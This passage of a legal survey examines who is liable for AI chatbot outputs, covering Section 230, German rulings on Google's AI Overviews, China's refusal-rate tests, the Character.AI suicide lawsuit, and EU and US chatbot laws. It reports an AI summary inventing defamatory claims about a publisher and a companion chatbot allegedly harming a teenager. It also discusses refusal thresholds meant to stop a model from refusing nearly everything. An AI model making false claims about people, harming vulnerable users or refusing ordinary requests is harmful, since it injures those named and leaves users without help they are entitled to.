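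### Whether a generated answer is the company's own statement

Outside these special rules, responsibility for an output often depends on whether the law treats it as the company's own words or somebody else's. In the United States, Section 230 of the 1996 Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. The EU's Digital Services Act protects a hosting service from liability for its users' illegal content if the service does not know about it or removes it quickly after finding out.

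Both rules assume that another person wrote the content. This is true when a user posts an insult on a social network, but a chatbot composes its own reply. Section 230 does not protect anyone who is even partly responsible for creating or developing the information, and that description fits a chatbot's operator fairly well. An operator could answer that the words come from the training data or the user's request, an argument that is stronger when the chatbot quotes a source directly than when it invents a crime. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a 2023 Supreme Court hearing that AI-generated content might fall outside the protection, but the Court did not decide the question in that case.

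On 28 May 2026 a German regional court, LG München I (2026), ruled under European law on Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results. Someone had searched for a publishing company's name with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested. The summary answered yes, stating that the company was known for dubious business practices. It also linked the publisher to unrelated firms, accused it of luring customers into subscriptions, and advised readers not to pay unjustified demands.

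The court held that these were Google's own statements. The summary answered the question in its own words and under its own headings and, more importantly, made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. The first source it cited, a law firm's article, did not mention the publisher. Google therefore could not rely on the protection for hosts, or on the German rule that a search engine has to act only after someone reports an obvious violation.

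Google argued that users could follow the links and check. LG München I answered that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if the reader could disprove it with more research. It added that the summaries would lose much of their usefulness if everyone had to verify them. The court also reasoned that if Google were not responsible, nobody would be, because the publisher could not sue the websites, which had never made the false claims.

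Some of the reaction to the judgment missed its limits. It is a preliminary injunction backed by fines of up to €250,000 per violation, and it does not award compensation. The court did not decide whether a company must check a summary before anyone complains, because the publisher had complained twice and Google had not corrected the text in time. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* notes that two of the publisher's claims failed. One concerned a sentence that appeared in neither summary, although readers might have inferred it. Google said it would appeal (Reuters, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*, 2026).

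Four days after the Munich ruling, LG Berlin II (2026) decided a different dispute in Google's favour. A perfume distributor objected that AI summaries named its brands and pointed users to cheaper imitations. The Berlin court found that Google was not using the trademarks to advertise its own goods. According to SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), the court emphasised that the summaries reflected the search results and linked each statement to one of them.

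The two cases are compatible, since one concerned reputation and the other trademarks. Together they suggest that a company takes on more responsibility as its system adds more to its sources. Companies therefore have a good reason to check summaries against the linked pages, which the Munich court thought feasible. A company whose chatbot answers without any sources would seem to have an even weaker claim to be a neutral host. But this reasoning helps only people or companies that an output names. It doesn't help when a summary leaves out one side of the argument about rent control, because the omission injures nobody's reputation, even if the summary is largely the company's own work.

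In China, a regulation called the Interim Measures holds companies that offer generative AI services to the public, including through an API, responsible for the outputs as producers of the content. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model through further training and report the matter to the authorities. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms.

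The 2024 technical document turns this into tests. A company draws at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Limiting both errors is sensible because a company could otherwise pass with a model that refuses nearly everything. The problem is who decides which questions a model should refuse, since a model can do well on these tests and still be unable to discuss criticism of the Chinese government.

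### Compensation for injuries

American courts have begun to treat chatbots as products, which can make a company liable for an unsafe design. In the leading case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had spent months talking to characters on the companion service Character.AI. She argued that its makers had designed it to seem like a real person and released it to teenagers without adequate protection.

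In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of a federal court in Florida let most of the suit against Google and Character.AI over a teenager's suicide proceed. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. She therefore treated the app as a product for claims arising from its design, but not for claims arising from the ideas or expressions in it.

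The judge also let claims against Google proceed. AI Laws' *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* discusses one theory, which treats a language model as a component of the finished app, like a faulty brake in a car. Under this theory, a court could hold a model provider responsible for injuries caused by another firm's product. But the facts were unusual because Garcia alleged that Google had been closely involved in developing the technology, so the theory may be harder to use against a provider that only sells access through an API.

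The defendants argued that the US Constitution protected the chatbot's words as speech. Judge Conway was not ready to accept this so early in the case, but she did not rule that AI output can never be speech. She found that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", according to Futurism.

The decision shows little more than that such claims can survive an early attempt to dismiss them, when a judge assumes that the plaintiff's account of the facts is true. The parties settled in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective and no higher court reviewed the reasoning. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, warned that early victories like this one might give plaintiffs false hope.

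The line between design and ideas is also hard to apply to biased output. A missing age check is clearly a matter of design. When a chatbot steers women towards care work, the cause may be the developer's choice of training data, which is a design decision, but the complaint is about the idea in the reply. A political slant is even more a matter of ideas, so this ruling offers little help to someone who objects to one.

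Europe's new Product Liability Directive draws a similar boundary. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person can claim against the makers of both the finished product and a defective component, and courts can order companies to disclose evidence. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. Discrimination or a breach of privacy is not enough by itself for a claim, so a jobseeker who got stereotyped careers advice from a chatbot could not use the directive, though the family of someone who followed its dangerous dieting advice might.

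Some American states are writing rules specifically for chatbots. Two California laws took effect in January 2026. One requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts and to take extra precautions with children. A person injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The other law prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but it does not decide which of them should pay.

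A 2025 New York Senate bill, S7263, would make a chatbot's "proprietor" liable if the chatbot gives advice that only a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, may give. A proprietor could not avoid liability just by telling users that they are talking to a machine. Proprietors include anyone who owns, operates or deploys the chatbot, but not outside developers who license the technology to them. A small clinic that bought a chatbot would therefore be liable for such advice, but the company that trained the model would not, unless it also ran its own chatbot.

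### Media law and public debate

Laws on media pluralism protect the variety of sources people can choose from. The European Media Freedom Act, most of which has applied since August 2025, requires member states to assess whether media mergers would endanger pluralism and editorial independence. It also requires very large platforms to warn recognised media outlets and let them reply before restricting their content under the platform's own rules. To qualify for this protection, an outlet must declare that any AI-generated material it publishes is subject to human review or editorial control.

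Media law applies to services with an editor who is responsible for what they publish, so it neither protects a chatbot's reply as journalism nor requires the reply to represent different views. A newspaper that publishes a chatbot's summary after an editor has checked it is covered like any other newspaper, but media law hardly applies to an answer the same chatbot gives a reader directly.

The Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the Commission has designated them, to assess and reduce risks to elections, public debate and media pluralism. A small company has no comparable duty for its chatbot. Under the July amendments to the AI Act, the risk assessment is also the starting point for examining an AI system that is part of a designated service or qualifies as one itself. The assessment covers Google's AI summaries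 because they are part of Google Search. The European Commission's *Targeted consultation on the draft revised election guidelines* proposes measures that designated services should take against risks from generative AI.

This is a duty to manage risks, not to give balanced answers, and a regulator would struggle to extend it to require balance. Unlike counting newspapers or measuring a broadcaster's market share, counting the viewpoints in millions of private conversations would require the regulator to decide first which viewpoints are reasonable.

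The AI Act gives the public a little help in judging what it reads. Providers must mark generated text, images and sound so that software can recognise them, but a mark does not show what a one-sided text left out. The Act's AI literacy duty covers companies' staff and others who operate systems for them, not the people who read the outputs. The July amendments weakened this duty, so companies must support literacy but need not guarantee any particular level.

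The law therefore applies most to outputs in use, through defamation law, removal deadlines and most of the new chatbot laws, usually after an identifiable person has been harmed. It applies less to training, and outside China mainly through documentation requirements, government purchasing conditions and the choice of safeguards under the new EU ban. It applies least to public debate, and it barely covers lawful political slant in a private chatbot.
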